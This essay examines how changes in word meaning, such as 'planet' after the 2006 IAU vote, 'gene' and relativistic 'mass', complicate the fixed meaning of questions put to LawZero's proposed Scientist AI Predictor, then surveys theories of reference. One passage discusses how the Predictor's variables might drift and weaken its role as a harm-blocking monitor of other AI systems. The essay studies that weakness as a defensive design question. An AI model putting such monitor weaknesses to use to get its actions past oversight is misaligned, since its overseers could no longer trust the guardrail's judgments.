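# Conceptual change, semantic drift and the fixed meaning of questions put to AI world models

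## What has to stay fixed when a question is put to a world model?

Words can change meaning in several ways. A new theory can replace the concept behind a word, as happened to "mass" in physics, which philosophers of science call conceptual change. In semantic drift, a community comes to use a word differently without anyone deciding to change it. In a redefinition, a body with the authority to do so adopts a new definition on a known date, as the International Astronomical Union did for "planet" in August 2006. Human readers handle most of these changes without effort. For example, someone who finds nine planets listed in a 1990 astronomy textbook understands that Pluto counted as a planet then.

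The same changes raise a problem for AI systems that some researchers now propose, which would answer questions by giving the probability that a sentence is true. The answers would come from a world model, the system's learned account of how the world is and works, which users would query in ordinary sentences. A probability of 0.97 is useful only to someone who knows which claim it applies to. If "planet" had one sense in half of the texts the system learned from and has another for the person asking, the probability may apply to a different claim from the one the person had in mind.

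### The Scientist AI Predictor

The main example of such a system is the Scientist AI, which Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would have no goals of its own, and would pair a world model that generates theories to explain data with an inference machine that answers questions. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led that work, founded the non-profit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build it. A formal safety case followed in July 2026. LawZero's release announcing it, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), makes clear that the safety case rests on assumptions, and the case comes with proposed experiments to test them.

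The system is still being built. In July 2026, NVIDIA donated computing resources, which LawZero (2026) intends to use to train and evaluate core components. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* (November 2026) reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. They would first be used to estimate the probability that another AI's action causes harm, and to block the action if the risk crosses a threshold. Which actions they block may then depend a good deal on what "harm" means in a sentence.

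The Predictor is the centre of the design. It takes a query $y$ and a context $x$ and returns $Q(y \mid x)$, its estimate of the probability that $y$ is true given $x$. Training pushes this estimate towards the Bayesian posterior, which comes from starting with a broad prior over causal models of the world and updating it on the whole dataset.

For every admissible sentence $s$ there is a statement-variable $v_s$, which is 1 if the assertion that $s$ expresses is true and 0 if it is not. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) explains that in older probabilistic models, a variable gets its meaning from examples that the designers supply. A statement-variable gets its meaning from a piece of text instead. Anything that a little natural language can express has its own variable, so the number of variables is enormous. The system will never have seen examples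 of most of them, so the wording alone has to fix what they mean.

A statement put to a world model has to describe a determinate property of the world. "Hello!" and "Red is the best color" fail this test, though adding context can make them qualify, as in "Yoshua prefers the color red over others". The designers give "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030" as a valid example. The date fixes the day of the rain, but the sentence leaves open whether drizzle counts and where Montreal ends (the city absorbed its neighbours in 2002 and lost some of them again in 2006).

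### Who said what, and when

Most text is not a record of facts, because people lie, guess and repeat each other. LawZero's answer is to prepare the training data so that every record is of exactly one of two kinds. A factual observation gives a directly measured value, the output of a computation that somebody ran, or a proven statement. Everything else becomes a communication act, which records that a named source said something, along with the venue and the time. *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, gives the example of turning "I have an apple" into "Newton said 'I have an apple' in 1666". Such a record can be true even when the statement it reports is false, as with a record that Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth.

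The truth of the original claim then becomes a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observes and the system must infer. Whenever a source asserts some claim $x$, the design requires the variable for "$x$ is true" to be among the candidate explanations of why the source asserted it. A second component, the Explainer, proposes these explanations, and the Predictor assigns them probabilities. Without this rule, a system could become very good at predicting what people write without ever estimating whether they are right. Bengio told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs an interview podcast, that with the rule, many people writing that the Earth is flat need not raise the probability that it is, because "these people share a false belief" better explains why they write it.

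Under this rule, a change of meaning can look like a factual disagreement, because the same words name both the content of a claim and the latent variable. Suppose a 1990 textbook contains "There are nine planets" and a 2026 textbook contains "There are eight planets". Each record has a date, but it applies only to the act of writing, and the latent variables for the two sentences are undated. Taken at face value, the books contradict each other and one author is wrong, which makes it harder to pool their evidence. The Explainer may propose any statement as an explanation, including "astronomers used 'planet' more broadly in 1990", and can use the timestamps to support it. But while it must consider the truth of $x$ as a candidate explanation, it doesn't have to consider what $x$ meant to its author.

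### Semantic coverage

LawZero's term for getting the meaning right is semantic coverage. A Predictor has semantic coverage for a family of queries if it does not confidently exclude the intended reading of a query, except where the data rule that reading out by deduction. Any remaining ambiguity must appear as uncertainty in the answer. LawZero includes semantic coverage in its definition of an accurate Predictor. It assumes that semantic coverage will arise with enough data and computation, partly because existing language models already understand language well and partly because of how the variables would acquire their meanings from use.

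One natural way to write the requirement down is as an average over possible meanings $m$ of the sentence $s$:

$$P(s) = \sum_m P(m \mid s)\; P(s \text{ is true} \mid m)$$

Suppose the Predictor gives 90% to the current sense of "planet" and 10% to the 1990 sense, and has no doubts about astronomy. "There are eight planets" is true in the current sense and false in the 1990 sense, so the Predictor answers 0.9. A Predictor that is certain of the current sense, but gives 10% to the existence of a large undiscovered planet beyond Neptune (some astronomers suspect one), also answers 0.9. The user sees the same number in both cases, although astronomical observations could resolve only the second uncertainty. The definition also refers to "the intended reading" as if there were always one, and it doesn't specify whose intention counts when the author of the evidence and the author of the question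 lived decades apart.

LawZero specifies what a record must look like after preparation and requires the Predictor to train only on such records. It does not offer a finished algorithm for turning a library of old textbooks into these records, let alone one that detects when two of the textbooks use "planet" differently.

The later parts of the safety case discuss a different sort of semantic drift, in which the Predictor's own variable might slide away from the meaning its designers intended. LawZero replies that isolated slips are not dangerous unless they line up in favour of a particular harm, and that doubt about a meaning should make the guardrail more cautious. Bengio raised the same worry when a listener asked which part of the programme might prove hardest. He had arguments against it but could not completely rule it out, and he suggested testing whether the variables have the meaning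 they would have in an ordinary language model. That seems a reasonable check for a Predictor whose variables have drifted. It would probably miss a change in the language itself, because the ordinary model learned from the same mixture of old and new texts. The tests listed in the safety case compare paraphrases, translations, entailments and contradictions, but none compares the same sentence at two different dates. LawZero requires the causal laws governing the future to be the ones that governed the past, but it has no similar requirement for the meanings of words.

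Requiring honest answers does not fix a question's meaning either. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines an answer as truthful if it matches the actual value of the variable the question is about, and as honest if it gives the value the answering agent finds most probable. Both definitions assume the question already refers to a particular variable. Answering "yes" to "Are there eight planets?" can be truthful and honest if "planet" has its 2006 definition, but the same answer is false if the word is used as it was in 1990.

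### The parts of "There are eight planets"

To see what determines what the sentence refers to, it helps to separate its parts. The first is the string, four English words in a certain order. The string is the easiest part to hold fixed, but doing so guarantees very little, since it was the same in 1990 as it is now.

The intension of "planet" is the rule or condition that determines what the word applies to. Since 2006, the official rule for the solar system has required a planet to orbit the Sun, have enough mass for its gravity to make it nearly round, and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. In 1990 there was no official rule, only a practice of applying the word to certain large bodies.

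The extension of "planet" is the set of things the word applies to, which included nine bodies in 1990 and includes eight now that Pluto is excluded. Two terms can have the same extension but different intensions. "Body that orbits the Sun and has at least the mass of Mercury" picks out the same eight known objects as the official definition. But if astronomers found a body as massive as Mercury orbiting the Sun in a crowded belt of debris, it would fit that description and not the official definition.

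Reference is the relation between a term and the thing, kind or quantity it picks out. It is clearest with names. "Pluto" referred to the same lump of rock and ice before and after the vote. Reference is harder to settle for a general word like "planet", which might pick out a kind that existed all along, about which astronomers could be mistaken, or only whatever astronomers agree to call planets. If it picks out a kind that existed all along, the 1990 textbook may have been wrong about Pluto even in its own sense of "planet".

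(The sentence has other loose ends that have nothing to do with time. "Eight" may mean "at least eight", in which case the sentence was true in 1990 too, and "there are" may take in the planets of other stars, of which astronomers know thousands. From here on it means that the Sun has exactly eight.)

### Four reasons for a different answer

Suppose someone asks a system a question in 1990 and again, in the same words, in 2026, and the answers differ. There are four possible reasons. The part of the world the question describes may have changed, the system may have different evidence, people may have decided to change what a word means, or its meaning may have changed without anyone deciding it should.

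A false sentence can become true because the world has changed. "More than six billion people are alive" was false in 1990, when there were a little over five billion, and is true now. Adding a date to the sentence solves only this problem. "On January 1st, 1990, the Sun had eight planets" is dated, but it is true in today's sense of "planet" and false in the sense used in 1990.

The evidence may have changed while the world stayed the same. Some stars other than the Sun had planets in 1990, but astronomers confirmed none until 1992. A good Predictor would have given the sentence "Some stars other than the Sun have planets" a middling or fairly high probability in 1990 and would give it a probability very close to 1 today. This change is desirable because it reflects learning from new evidence.

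The answer to a question may change because somebody has redefined a term in it. In August 2006 the number of planets in the solar system fell from nine to eight because astronomers changed the definition of "planet", although the objects themselves had not changed. A redefinition need not change the answer. In 2019 metrologists stopped defining the kilogram as the mass of a metal cylinder near Paris and defined it through a constant of physics instead. They chose the constant's value so that a one-kilogram bag of flour would still have a mass of one kilogram.

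The reference may also have shifted without anyone deciding to change it. A computer scientist in 1990 would have read "Crypto is older than the computer" as a true sentence about cryptography, because people used ciphers in antiquity. Most readers in 2026 take "crypto" to mean cryptocurrency, which makes the sentence false. The history of ciphers has not changed, but the shift in meaning did depend on an earlier change in the world, the invention of cryptocurrency.

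Evidence and definitions often change together. The vote on "planet" followed the discovery of other bodies beyond Neptune, one of them more massive than Pluto, so new evidence prompted the new definition. The two kinds of change are still worth separating because they call for different responses. If the evidence changed, the old answer was a reasonable estimate that has since been improved, but if the definition changed, the old answer may have been correct, and correcting it would be a mistake.

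### Three policies

When the terms in a sentence have changed meaning, a system can answer in one of three ways. It can use a past meaning, the sense the terms had in a given community at a stated earlier time, such as when the sentence was written. It can use the present meaning, the sense current in the relevant community when the user asks. Or it can use a reformed meaning, an improved sense that someone has proposed for a stated purpose, whether or not the community has adopted it.

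The policies give different results for "There are eight planets". The sentence is false in the 1990 sense of "planet" and true in the present official sense. Some planetary scientists would like to count every body that is massive enough to be round and too small to be a star, including moons. In that sense the sentence is also false, because the Sun has more than a hundred planets.

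## How did the meanings of "planet", "gene" and "mass" change?

Answering a question using a past sense of a term requires knowing what that sense was, who used it and when. For some scientific terms, the historical record is good enough to establish this, though it rarely contains a clear list of dated definitions.

### From wandering lights to minor planets

To the ancient Greeks, a planet was any bright object that moved against the background of the fixed stars. *How do you define a planet?* (Howells, 2026) lists seven: Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn, the Sun and the Moon. The Greeks did not count the Earth as a planet because they thought it stood still. As astronomers accepted Copernicus's theory of 1543, in which the Earth moves around the Sun, they stopped counting the Sun as a planet and began counting the Earth. An astronomer in 1700 would therefore have accepted the sentence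 "The Earth is a planet", which one in 1500 would have rejected.

Astronomers had learned that the Earth moves, but they had also changed how they used the word "planet". Someone who accepted the new astronomy but kept the word's old meaning would still have called the Sun a planet, because it wanders across the sky as seen from the Earth.

The Moon's classification is less clear. Howells gives the new meaning of "planet" as an object that orbits the Sun, which excludes moons. But Metzger, Grundy and colleagues (2021), in *Moons Are Planets*, searched publications in five languages and found astronomers classing moons as planets until the 1920s. Galileo announced in 1610 that he had found four planets circling Jupiter, and Huygens and Cassini used the same word for the moons of Saturn. Galileo had a reason to count moons as planets, because he argued from the Moon's rough surface that the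 planets were bodies like the Earth, and this argument works only if the Moon is one of them. Astronomers in 1610 knew of eleven planets by Galileo's usage but six by Howells's definition.

Some of these researchers have a stake in the history, because they want both Pluto and the large moons to count as planets today. One of them, Alan Stern, leads NASA's New Horizons mission to Pluto. Still, Galileo's wording is on record. Astronomers slowly stopped calling moons planets, and Metzger told *Astronomy* magazine ("How asteroids lost their planethood", 2022) that he had found no discussion of that decision anywhere.

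The asteroids' loss of planet status is harder to date. Giuseppe Piazzi found Ceres on 1 January 1801, in a gap between Mars and Jupiter where a popular numerical rule predicted a planet, and astronomers had found three more small bodies nearby by 1807. William Herschel, the discoverer of Uranus, thought they were too small to be planets and proposed the word "asteroid", meaning star-like. Most astronomers added them to the list of planets anyway, and an 1828 textbook gave the total as eleven.

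Hilton's *When did the asteroids become minor planets?* traces the asteroids' separation from the planets to a problem with notation. Each planet had a symbol for use in tables, but by the end of 1851 there were fifteen asteroids, and some of their symbols were hard to draw. The symbol for Irene, a dove carrying an olive branch with a star on its head, was never drawn. Astronomers switched to numbers in circles without intending to reclassify the asteroids, but editors began listing them in order of discovery instead of by distance from the Sun, which set them apart from the planets. Hilton therefore places the change in the 1850s and 1860s.

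Metzger, Sykes and colleagues (2018), in *The Reclassification of Asteroids from Planets to Non-Planets*, date asteroids' loss of planet status a century later. They quote an astronomer who celebrated the hundredth known primary planet in 1867, and a statement in a 1951 magazine that thousands of planets circle the Sun. They also found that the ratio of scholarly papers containing "small planet" or "minor planet" to those containing "asteroid" averaged about 44% from 1801 to 1957 and had dropped to 11% by 1961. They attribute the change to Gerard Kuiper's work in the early 1950s, in which he proposed that most asteroids had a different origin from the large planets, and to a large amount of new data on what asteroids are like. On this account, asteroids lost their status because of their physical nature, not because they share their orbits. This is relevant to Pluto, which fails the present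 definition of a planet because it shares its orbit.

The ratio is weaker evidence than the quotations. A writer can call an asteroid a "minor planet" without thinking it is a planet, as many astronomers now do with "dwarf planet". Hughes and Marsden's *Planet, Asteroid, Minor Planet* also charts the word "asteroid" spreading much later, over the last decades of the twentieth century. But Hilton himself notes that a leading German journal indexed asteroids under planets until 1932. Perhaps astronomers began listing asteroids separately in the 1860s and stopped calling them planets in the 1950s. If so, "Is Ceres a planet?" had no settled answer for about ninety years.

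### The vote of 2006

Pluto joined the list in 1930 as the ninth planet. The International Astronomical Union (IAU) later took up the question of its status partly because of the rules for naming new bodies. In 2005 astronomers announced the body later named Eris. The IAU had a procedure for naming small bodies but no separate one for planets, and its leaders thought they had to decide whether Eris was a planet before anyone could name it. Metzger and colleagues think the IAU should have changed the naming rules and left the definition of "planet" alone.

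The draft definition of "planet" that the IAU (2006) announced in August would have given us twelve planets: the present eight, Ceres, and three "plutons", including Pluto. More would have followed. Astronomers who study orbits objected that the draft left out their field. Within days they wrote a replacement, which members approved in Prague on 24 August.

The adopted text requires a planet to orbit the Sun, be nearly round and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. A body other than a moon that meets only the first two conditions is a dwarf planet. In reporting the result, the IAU (2006) described planets and dwarf planets as two distinct classes, so a dwarf planet is not a planet. A companion resolution would have changed "planet" to "classical planet", leaving room for dwarf planets to be another kind of planet, but it failed with 91 votes in favour. Stern had coined "dwarf planet"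 in 1991 purely as a label for size, by analogy with dwarf stars, which are a kind of star.

The text gives a rule and then lists the eight planets by name in a footnote. Metzger and colleagues object that a rule and a list serve different purposes. If astronomers found a large body dominating an orbit far beyond Neptune, it would satisfy the rule but would not be on the list.

Nobody counted the vote on the definition. The IAU reported a great majority, but Owen Gingerich, who chaired the committee behind the first draft and watched the vote by livestream, remembered a margin of about six votes in 400. (A proposal on what to call Pluto-like objects failed by 183 votes to 186 in the same session, and he may have had that one in mind.)

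### Rival definitions and how many planets they give

"Cleared the neighbourhood" is vague. In Mann (2026), *Pluto Got Demoted 20 Years Ago*, the NASA scientist Ravi Kumar Kopparapu points out that not even the Earth or Jupiter has cleared its orbit, since asteroids travel along or near both. Margot, Gladman and Yang (2024), in *Quantitative Criteria for Defining Planets*, deal with this by asking whether a body is able to clear its zone within ten billion years, whatever happens to be in the zone now. For the solar system their test comes down to one number:

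$$\Pi = 807\, m\, a^{-9/8}$$

Here $m$ is the body's mass in Earth masses and $a$ is its average distance from the Sun, with the Earth's distance as 1. A body passes if $\Pi$ is at least 1. The Earth scores 807 and Mars, the lowest of the eight planets, about 54. Ceres scores 0.04 and Pluto 0.03. No known body in the solar system scores between Ceres and Mars, so the exact threshold hardly matters there.

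But the score depends heavily on distance from the Sun. Pluto would score about 1.8 in the Earth's orbit and pass, while the Earth would fail at more than about 380 times its present distance. That is a flaw in the formula for anyone who thinks a planet should be a planet wherever it is. Margot and colleagues reply that orbits affect what bodies are like, and give the example of Jupiter's moon Io, which would have no volcanic activity if it orbited the Sun. They also ran a clustering algorithm on the masses of eighteen bodies that orbit the Sun, which put the eight planets in one group and the rest in another. But a division into three groups, with the giant planets separate from the rocky ones, fitted the masses equally well.

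Margot's earlier proposal, in *A Quantitative Criterion for Defining Planets* (2015), drops the test for roundness because a body able to clear its orbit is probably round. It also covers planets of other stars, which the 2006 text leaves out, and excludes anything above 13 Jupiter masses. The IAU adopted a separate working definition for planets of other stars in 2018. Mann reports that the IAU declined to take up the 2024 proposal at its assembly in Cape Town that year.

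Stern prefers the geophysical definition, which counts every round body too small to be a star as a planet, including Pluto and the Moon. In Science Friday's *Should Pluto be a planet again?* (2026), he said the very great majority of planetary scientists use it, though he cited no survey.

The number of planets it gives depends on how round a body must be. Russell (2025), in *The Minimum Mass of Planets, Dwarf Planets, and Planetary-scale Satellites*, compared the measured shapes of asteroids, moons and dwarf planets and found that everything above about $5 \times 10^{20}$ kg was round, whether rock or ice. Sixteen moons and eight dwarf planets (Ceres, Pluto, Eris, Haumea, Makemake, Gonggong, Quaoar and Orcus) exceed that mass, which makes 32 bodies with the eight official planets. Russell takes no side on whether moons are planets. Pearson (2026), in *Making Pluto a planet again sounds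 simple. It isn’t*, gives a much higher figure of more than a hundred new planets. The difference probably comes from small icy bodies that a looser threshold would include and whose shapes nobody has measured well.

| Sense of "planet" | Planets in the solar system |
|---|---|
| Wandering lights, ancient Greece | 7, including the Sun and the Moon |
| Textbook list, 1828 | 11, including four asteroids |
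| Usual schoolbook list, 1930 to 2006 | 9 |
| IAU draft, August 2006 | 12, with more to come |
| IAU definition, since 24 August 2006 | 8 |
| Able to clear its orbit (Margot and colleagues) | 8 |
| Round, using the minimum mass in Russell, moons included | 32 |
| Round, moons included, as counted by Pearson | More than 100 |

Astronomers keep finding objects that none of these senses was meant to cover. In July 2026 they reported a body almost as large as Jupiter circling a brown dwarf (an object between a planet and a star in mass), which in turn circles a star. When one of the discoverers polled about a hundred colleagues, 20% called the body a planet, 5% called it a moon and around 60% preferred a new word, "exosatellite".

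### The campaign of 2026

Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, reopened the argument in 2026. By early April he was urging President Trump to make Pluto a planet again by executive order. Later that month, on 28 April according to Wong (2026) in *Pluto isn’t a planet for the same reason whales aren’t fish*, he told a Senate committee that NASA was working on scientific papers to reopen the discussion. Scientific American's *NASA chief Jared Isaacman hints at campaign to make Pluto a planet* (2026) could not establish what those papers would study.

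n-tv's *Nasa-Chef entfacht Streit um Planetenstatus von Pluto neu* (2026) attributes his campaign mainly to national honour, since Pluto is the only planet that an American discovered. Brown (2026), who led the team that discovered Eris, replied in *Mike Brown is very sorry, but Pluto still isn’t a planet* on the twentieth anniversary of the vote that nostalgia, more than science, would drive any reversal. Down To Earth's *20 years of being an outcast* (2026) links the campaign to the glaciers and mountains that New Horizons photographed in 2015. Nobody disputes what the photographs show. They support calling Pluto a planet if a planet is a geologically interesting round body, but they have no bearing on whether Pluto can clear its orbit.

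An American president can tell federal agencies which words to use, but the IAU decides the official astronomical meaning of "planet". Its definition still stood in early December 2026, and its next General Assembly was due in Rome in 2027. Arizona, where Clyde Tombaugh discovered Pluto, had made Pluto its official state planet in 2024.

### Genes and how many there are

The Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen introduced "gene" in 1909 as a name for whatever in the germ cells accounts for an inherited trait, and he deliberately left open what that was. Thomas Hunt Morgan's group in New York then located genes on the chromosomes by breeding fruit flies. Paired chromosomes exchange segments, and the further apart two genes lie, the more often an exchange separates them. Alfred Sturtevant used these frequencies to draw the first genetic map in 1913. The classical gene that came out of this work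 resembled a bead on a string. It was the smallest unit that could mutate, the smallest that an exchange could separate, and the unit that affected a trait.

In the 1950s Seymour Benzer found that a single object could not be the unit of mutation, exchange and function all at once. He crossed large numbers of mutant viruses and showed that exchanges take place inside a single functional unit. The answer to "Can an exchange split a gene?" had been no, almost by definition, and it became yes. Benzer proposed a separate word for each unit ("muton", "recon" and "cistron"), but biologists mostly kept "gene" for the functional unit and dropped "muton" and "recon".

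By the early 1960s that unit was usually a stretch of DNA that specifies a protein. Biologists soon found exceptions. In 1977 they discovered that many genes lie in pieces, separated by DNA that the cell cuts out of its RNA copy of the gene, and that a cell can join the pieces in more than one way. The human gene CDKN2A yields two proteins with no sequence in common, because the cell reads some of the same DNA letters in two different groupings. Catalogues list it as one gene, but counting one gene per protein would make it two.

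The ENCODE project, a large effort to catalogue the working parts of the human genome, made gene boundaries even harder to draw. Its 2007 pilot study found that cells copy most of the DNA it examined into RNA at some point, in stretches that overlap and run from one supposed gene into the next. In response, Mark Gerstein and colleagues proposed that year to define a gene as a union of DNA sequences that encode a coherent set of functional products, which may overlap and may be proteins or RNA molecules. This definition covers the difficult cases, but it depends heavily on what counts as "functional", and biologists still disagree about how much of the RNA does anything useful.

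Estimates of the number of human genes have varied widely. In 1964 the geneticist Friedrich Vogel divided the amount of DNA in a cell by the length of a typical gene and got 6.7 million, which he found disturbingly high. A common figure in the 1990s was 100,000. In 2000 genome researchers opened a betting pool on the number. To settle the bets they had to define "gene", and they chose to count only genes that code for proteins. The bets ranged from just under 26,000 to more than 150,000. The lowest bet won in 2003, although it was still too high.

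GENCODE, a standard reference catalogue, listed about 19,400 human protein-coding genes in its October 2024 release. It also listed about 35,000 genes for long RNA molecules that do not code for proteins and about 7,500 for short ones, for a total of roughly 62,000. That total excludes nearly 15,000 "pseudogenes", which are mostly disabled copies of working genes. The claim "Humans have more than 50,000 genes" is therefore false if a gene has to code for a protein, but true if genes for non-coding RNA also count.

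The estimated number of protein-coding genes fell from 100,000 to fewer than 20,000 because the evidence improved, while the definition stayed roughly the same. The difference between 19,400 and 62,000 comes from how "gene" is defined. New evidence can also change the larger figure. GENCODE's count of long RNA genes rose from about 20,000 to about 35,000 during 2024 because new sequencing methods had found more of them. The philosopher Philip Kitcher and others have argued over a separate question, whether Johannsen's word and GENCODE's refer to the same things.

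### Mass, with and without speed

Isaac Newton defined mass in 1687 as the quantity of matter in a body, equal to its density times its volume. In his physics, a body's mass does not depend on its speed, and the mass of a whole is the sum of the masses of its parts.

Shortly after 1900 Walter Kaufmann found that fast electrons are harder to deflect than Newton's physics allows, as if their mass grew with their speed. Einstein's special theory of relativity of 1905 accounted for the effect but left physicists a choice about how to describe it. They could keep Newton's rule that momentum is mass times velocity and let the mass grow:

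$$m_{\text{rel}} = \frac{m_0}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

Here $m_0$ is the mass of the body at rest, $v$ its speed and $c$ the speed of light. At 80% of the speed of light, this "relativistic mass" is five thirds of the rest mass. They could instead use "mass" for $m_0$ alone and put the square root into the formula for momentum. Both descriptions predict the same deflection, so no experiment can distinguish between them.

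Many twentieth-century textbooks and Richard Feynman's lectures taught relativistic mass. Particle physicists preferred rest mass, which is the same for every observer, and in 1989 Lev Okun argued in *Physics Today* that everyone else should use it too. In research, "mass" now nearly always means rest mass. So the answer to "Does a body's mass increase as it speeds up?" was no in 1880, often yes in a 1950 classroom, and is no again today. Relativity led to the first change, but the second came from a preference about how to write down a theory that everyone already accepted.

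When the answer returned to "no", the word "mass" did not regain Newton's sense. Rest masses do not always add up to the rest mass of the whole. A helium nucleus, for example, has about 0.75% less mass than its two protons and two neutrons have separately. There is disagreement about what Newton's own word referred to, and the philosopher Hartry Field argued that it did not determinately refer to either of the two later quantities.

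### The kilogram

The unit of mass has also changed, for reasons unconnected with relativity. From 1889 the kilogram was defined as the mass of the international prototype, a platinum-iridium cylinder kept at Sèvres, near Paris, so the sentence "The prototype weighs exactly one kilogram" could not be false. Around 1990, metrologists compared the cylinder with its official copies and found that their masses had diverged by about 50 micrograms in a century, with most of the copies now heavier. The prototype may well have lost material, but under the definition it still weighed exactly one kilogram and the copies had gained mass.

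In November 2018 the General Conference on Weights and Measures voted to end this arrangement, effective 20 May 2019. It fixed the Planck constant, a constant of quantum physics, at exactly $6.62607015 \times 10^{-34}$ joule seconds. A joule second is a kilogram times a square metre per second, and physicists had already defined the metre and the second by other constants of nature, so fixing this number also fixes the kilogram.

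Since 2019 the kilogram has been defined by the Planck constant, which physicists had previously measured in units that depended on the prototype cylinder. They can now measure the cylinder instead, so "The prototype weighs exactly one kilogram" has become a claim that can be tested. At the changeover the prototype's mass was one kilogram, with an uncertainty of 10 micrograms. Later international comparisons put it 2 and then 7 micrograms below one kilogram, each time with an uncertainty of 20 micrograms. Taken strictly, the claim is almost certainly false, but no measurement has yet shown that it is.

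Something similar had happened once before, in the 1790s, when the French defined the kilogram as the mass of a litre of water and then adopted a metal standard. By modern measurements, a litre of water at its densest is about 25 milligrams short of a kilogram.

### Vote, spread, theory and standard

The change to "planet" is the easiest of these to find because the vote has an exact date and a published text. The vote fixed the official sense, but other senses remain in use. Stern and his colleagues, for example, still call Pluto a planet in scientific papers. Knowing that a text was written after 2006 is therefore not enough to tell which sense its author used.

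People gradually stopped calling asteroids and moons planets, and relativistic mass went out of fashion in the same way. These are cases of semantic drift, which can be dated only to a range of decades when both senses were current. Much of the history of "gene" is also semantic drift, even though individual discoveries prompted many of the steps. Benzer and Gerstein both proposed definitions, but no body had the authority to impose one on biologists.

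Copernicus and Einstein changed concepts through their theories, and a sentence written before such a change can easily look like a plain mistake. An astronomer who said in 1500 that the Earth was not a planet was wrong to think that it stood still. But "planet" then meant a light that wanders across the sky, and the astronomer was right that the Earth was not one.

Delegates voted to redefine the kilogram by a new standard, as astronomers had voted to redefine "planet". The astronomers knew that their definition would remove Pluto from the list of planets, but the metrologists waited until their measurements of the Planck constant were good enough for the new kilogram to match the old one to within about ten parts in a billion.

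## Does an old term still refer to the same thing after the theory has changed?

An astronomer who called Pluto a planet in 1990 and one who denies it in 2026 contradict each other only if "planet" refers to the same kind of body in both claims. If it refers to different kinds, both may be right. Comparing their definitions won't show which is the case, because people can define a term differently and still refer to the same thing. Philosophers have proposed several theories of what determines a term's reference, mostly with physics, chemistry and biology in mind, and these theories differ on whether old terms still refer to the same things.

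### Terms tied to descriptions

According to the descriptivist theory, which goes back to the German logician Gottlob Frege, speakers associate a description with a term, and the term refers to whatever fits the description. In Frege's example, speakers associate "the Evening Star" with a bright object in the west after sunset and "the Morning Star" with a bright object in the east before dawn, but both descriptions fit Venus. In 1967 Israel Scheffler used this example to explain how scientists with different concepts can still disagree. As Sankey explains in *The language of science* (2000), someone who says that the Evening Star is a star and someone who says that the Morning Star is a planet cannot both be right, because both are talking about Venus.

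The theory has a problem when a description turns out to be false. Hao's *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms* gives the example of the electron. Early experimenters believed that an electron has a definite position and momentum at every moment, but quantum mechanics, as physicists usually understand it, rules this out. If that belief was part of the description, "electron" referred to nothing in 1910, and Robert Millikan, who was then trying to measure the electron's charge, was not measuring the charge of anything. Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend held more generally that successive theories may not be about the same things.

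A descriptivist can relax the theory by requiring only that the most important part of the description be true. But someone then has to say which part is most important, and a physicist in 1910 might well have included the definite position.

### Terms tied to samples

In the 1970s Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed a causal theory of reference, in which a term gets its referent at a "baptism". For example, somebody points to a glass of water and introduces "water" as the name of that stuff and everything else of the same kind. Later speakers pick up the word from earlier ones, and the word keeps its referent as long as this chain leads back to the baptism. When nobody can see the thing being named, a speaker can name it by its effect. Putnam imagined Benjamin Franklin getting a shock from a kite string in a thunderstorm and introducing "electricity" as the name of whatever caused the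 shock.

In *Meaning and Reference* (1973), Putnam argued that descriptions do not determine reference. He imagined a planet just like Earth, except that a different compound, XYZ, fills the lakes and falls as rain. People there describe "water" exactly as English speakers on Earth do, as a clear liquid that quenches thirst and puts out fires. Yet in Putnam's view, which many philosophers share, the word refers to H₂O here and to XYZ there.

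If Putnam is right, a theory can change completely without changing what its terms refer to. Someone in 1700 who thought water was an element was wrong about H₂O, but was still talking about it. Sankey objects that the original causal theory leaves no room for reference to change. "Planet" is a counterexample, since it once applied to the Sun and not to the Earth. Defenders of the causal theory can allow later uses of a term to affect its reference, but then old and new theories may again be about different things.

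Pointing at a thing also leaves open which kind a new word names. The philosopher Kim Sterelny imagined a traveller who meets a catlike animal on Mars and names it a "schmat". The animal belongs to a species, but it is also a physical object, a living thing and an animal of a certain sex and age, so "schmat" could name any of these kinds. Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as", because the traveller has to name the animal *as* a member of one kind. Something in the traveller's mind must select that kind, and it is hard to see what could except a description.

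Weber argues in *Reference, Truth, and Biological Kinds* that the problem is worse for things biologists classify by function. Suppose somebody points at a chest and introduces "heart" as the name of the thumping thing inside and everything with the same function. A heart also makes noise and gives off heat, so "the same function" could cover far too much. To exclude the other things, the speaker has to mention pumping blood, and so must already know what hearts do.

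Weber asks whether "gene" covered the genes of bacteria in 1940, before biologists had found any. Morgan's group had used the term for the factors behind certain patterns of inheritance in fruit flies, and bacteria do not show those patterns. Biologists now count bacterial genes as genes because they determine the sequence of a protein or an RNA molecule. Morgan's group could not have meant "everything that determines such a sequence", since nobody knew then that genes did this.

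He concludes that Morgan's "gene" referred only to the genes of fruit flies and perhaps similar organisms, which are only some of what the word covers now. On this reading, many of Morgan's general claims are true, whereas most of them would be false if his word had also covered the genes of bacteria. This gives historians a good reason to prefer the narrow reading, but it doesn't show whether Morgan would have called a bacterial gene a "gene".

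### Phlogiston and the mixed theory

Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning by a substance called phlogiston, which they thought escaped from things as they burned. If they introduced "phlogiston" as a name for whatever causes burning, then on a purely causal theory of reference the word referred to oxygen and they were right that phlogiston exists, a conclusion few philosophers or chemists accept.

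Putnam proposed that a false description still picks something out if its author would have accepted a reasonable correction. He called this the principle of the benefit of the doubt. Niels Bohr's early description of the electron was wrong, but he later corrected it himself, so he had been referring to electrons even then. Correcting the description of phlogiston to make it refer to oxygen, however, would be unreasonable. Hao objects that Putnam gives no test for which corrections are reasonable.

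Stathis Psillos combines the causal theory with the descriptivist one. On the version he gave in 2012, a term refers to $x$ if and only if $R(x)$ holds, where

$$R(x) = x \text{ causes the phenomena } \phi, \text{ and } D(x)$$

Here $D$ describes how $x$ brings the phenomena about. For phlogiston, $\phi$ is burning and $D$ is roughly that $x$ escapes from the burning body. Oxygen helps cause burning, but it combines with the burning body. Nothing meets both conditions, so "phlogiston" refers to nothing.

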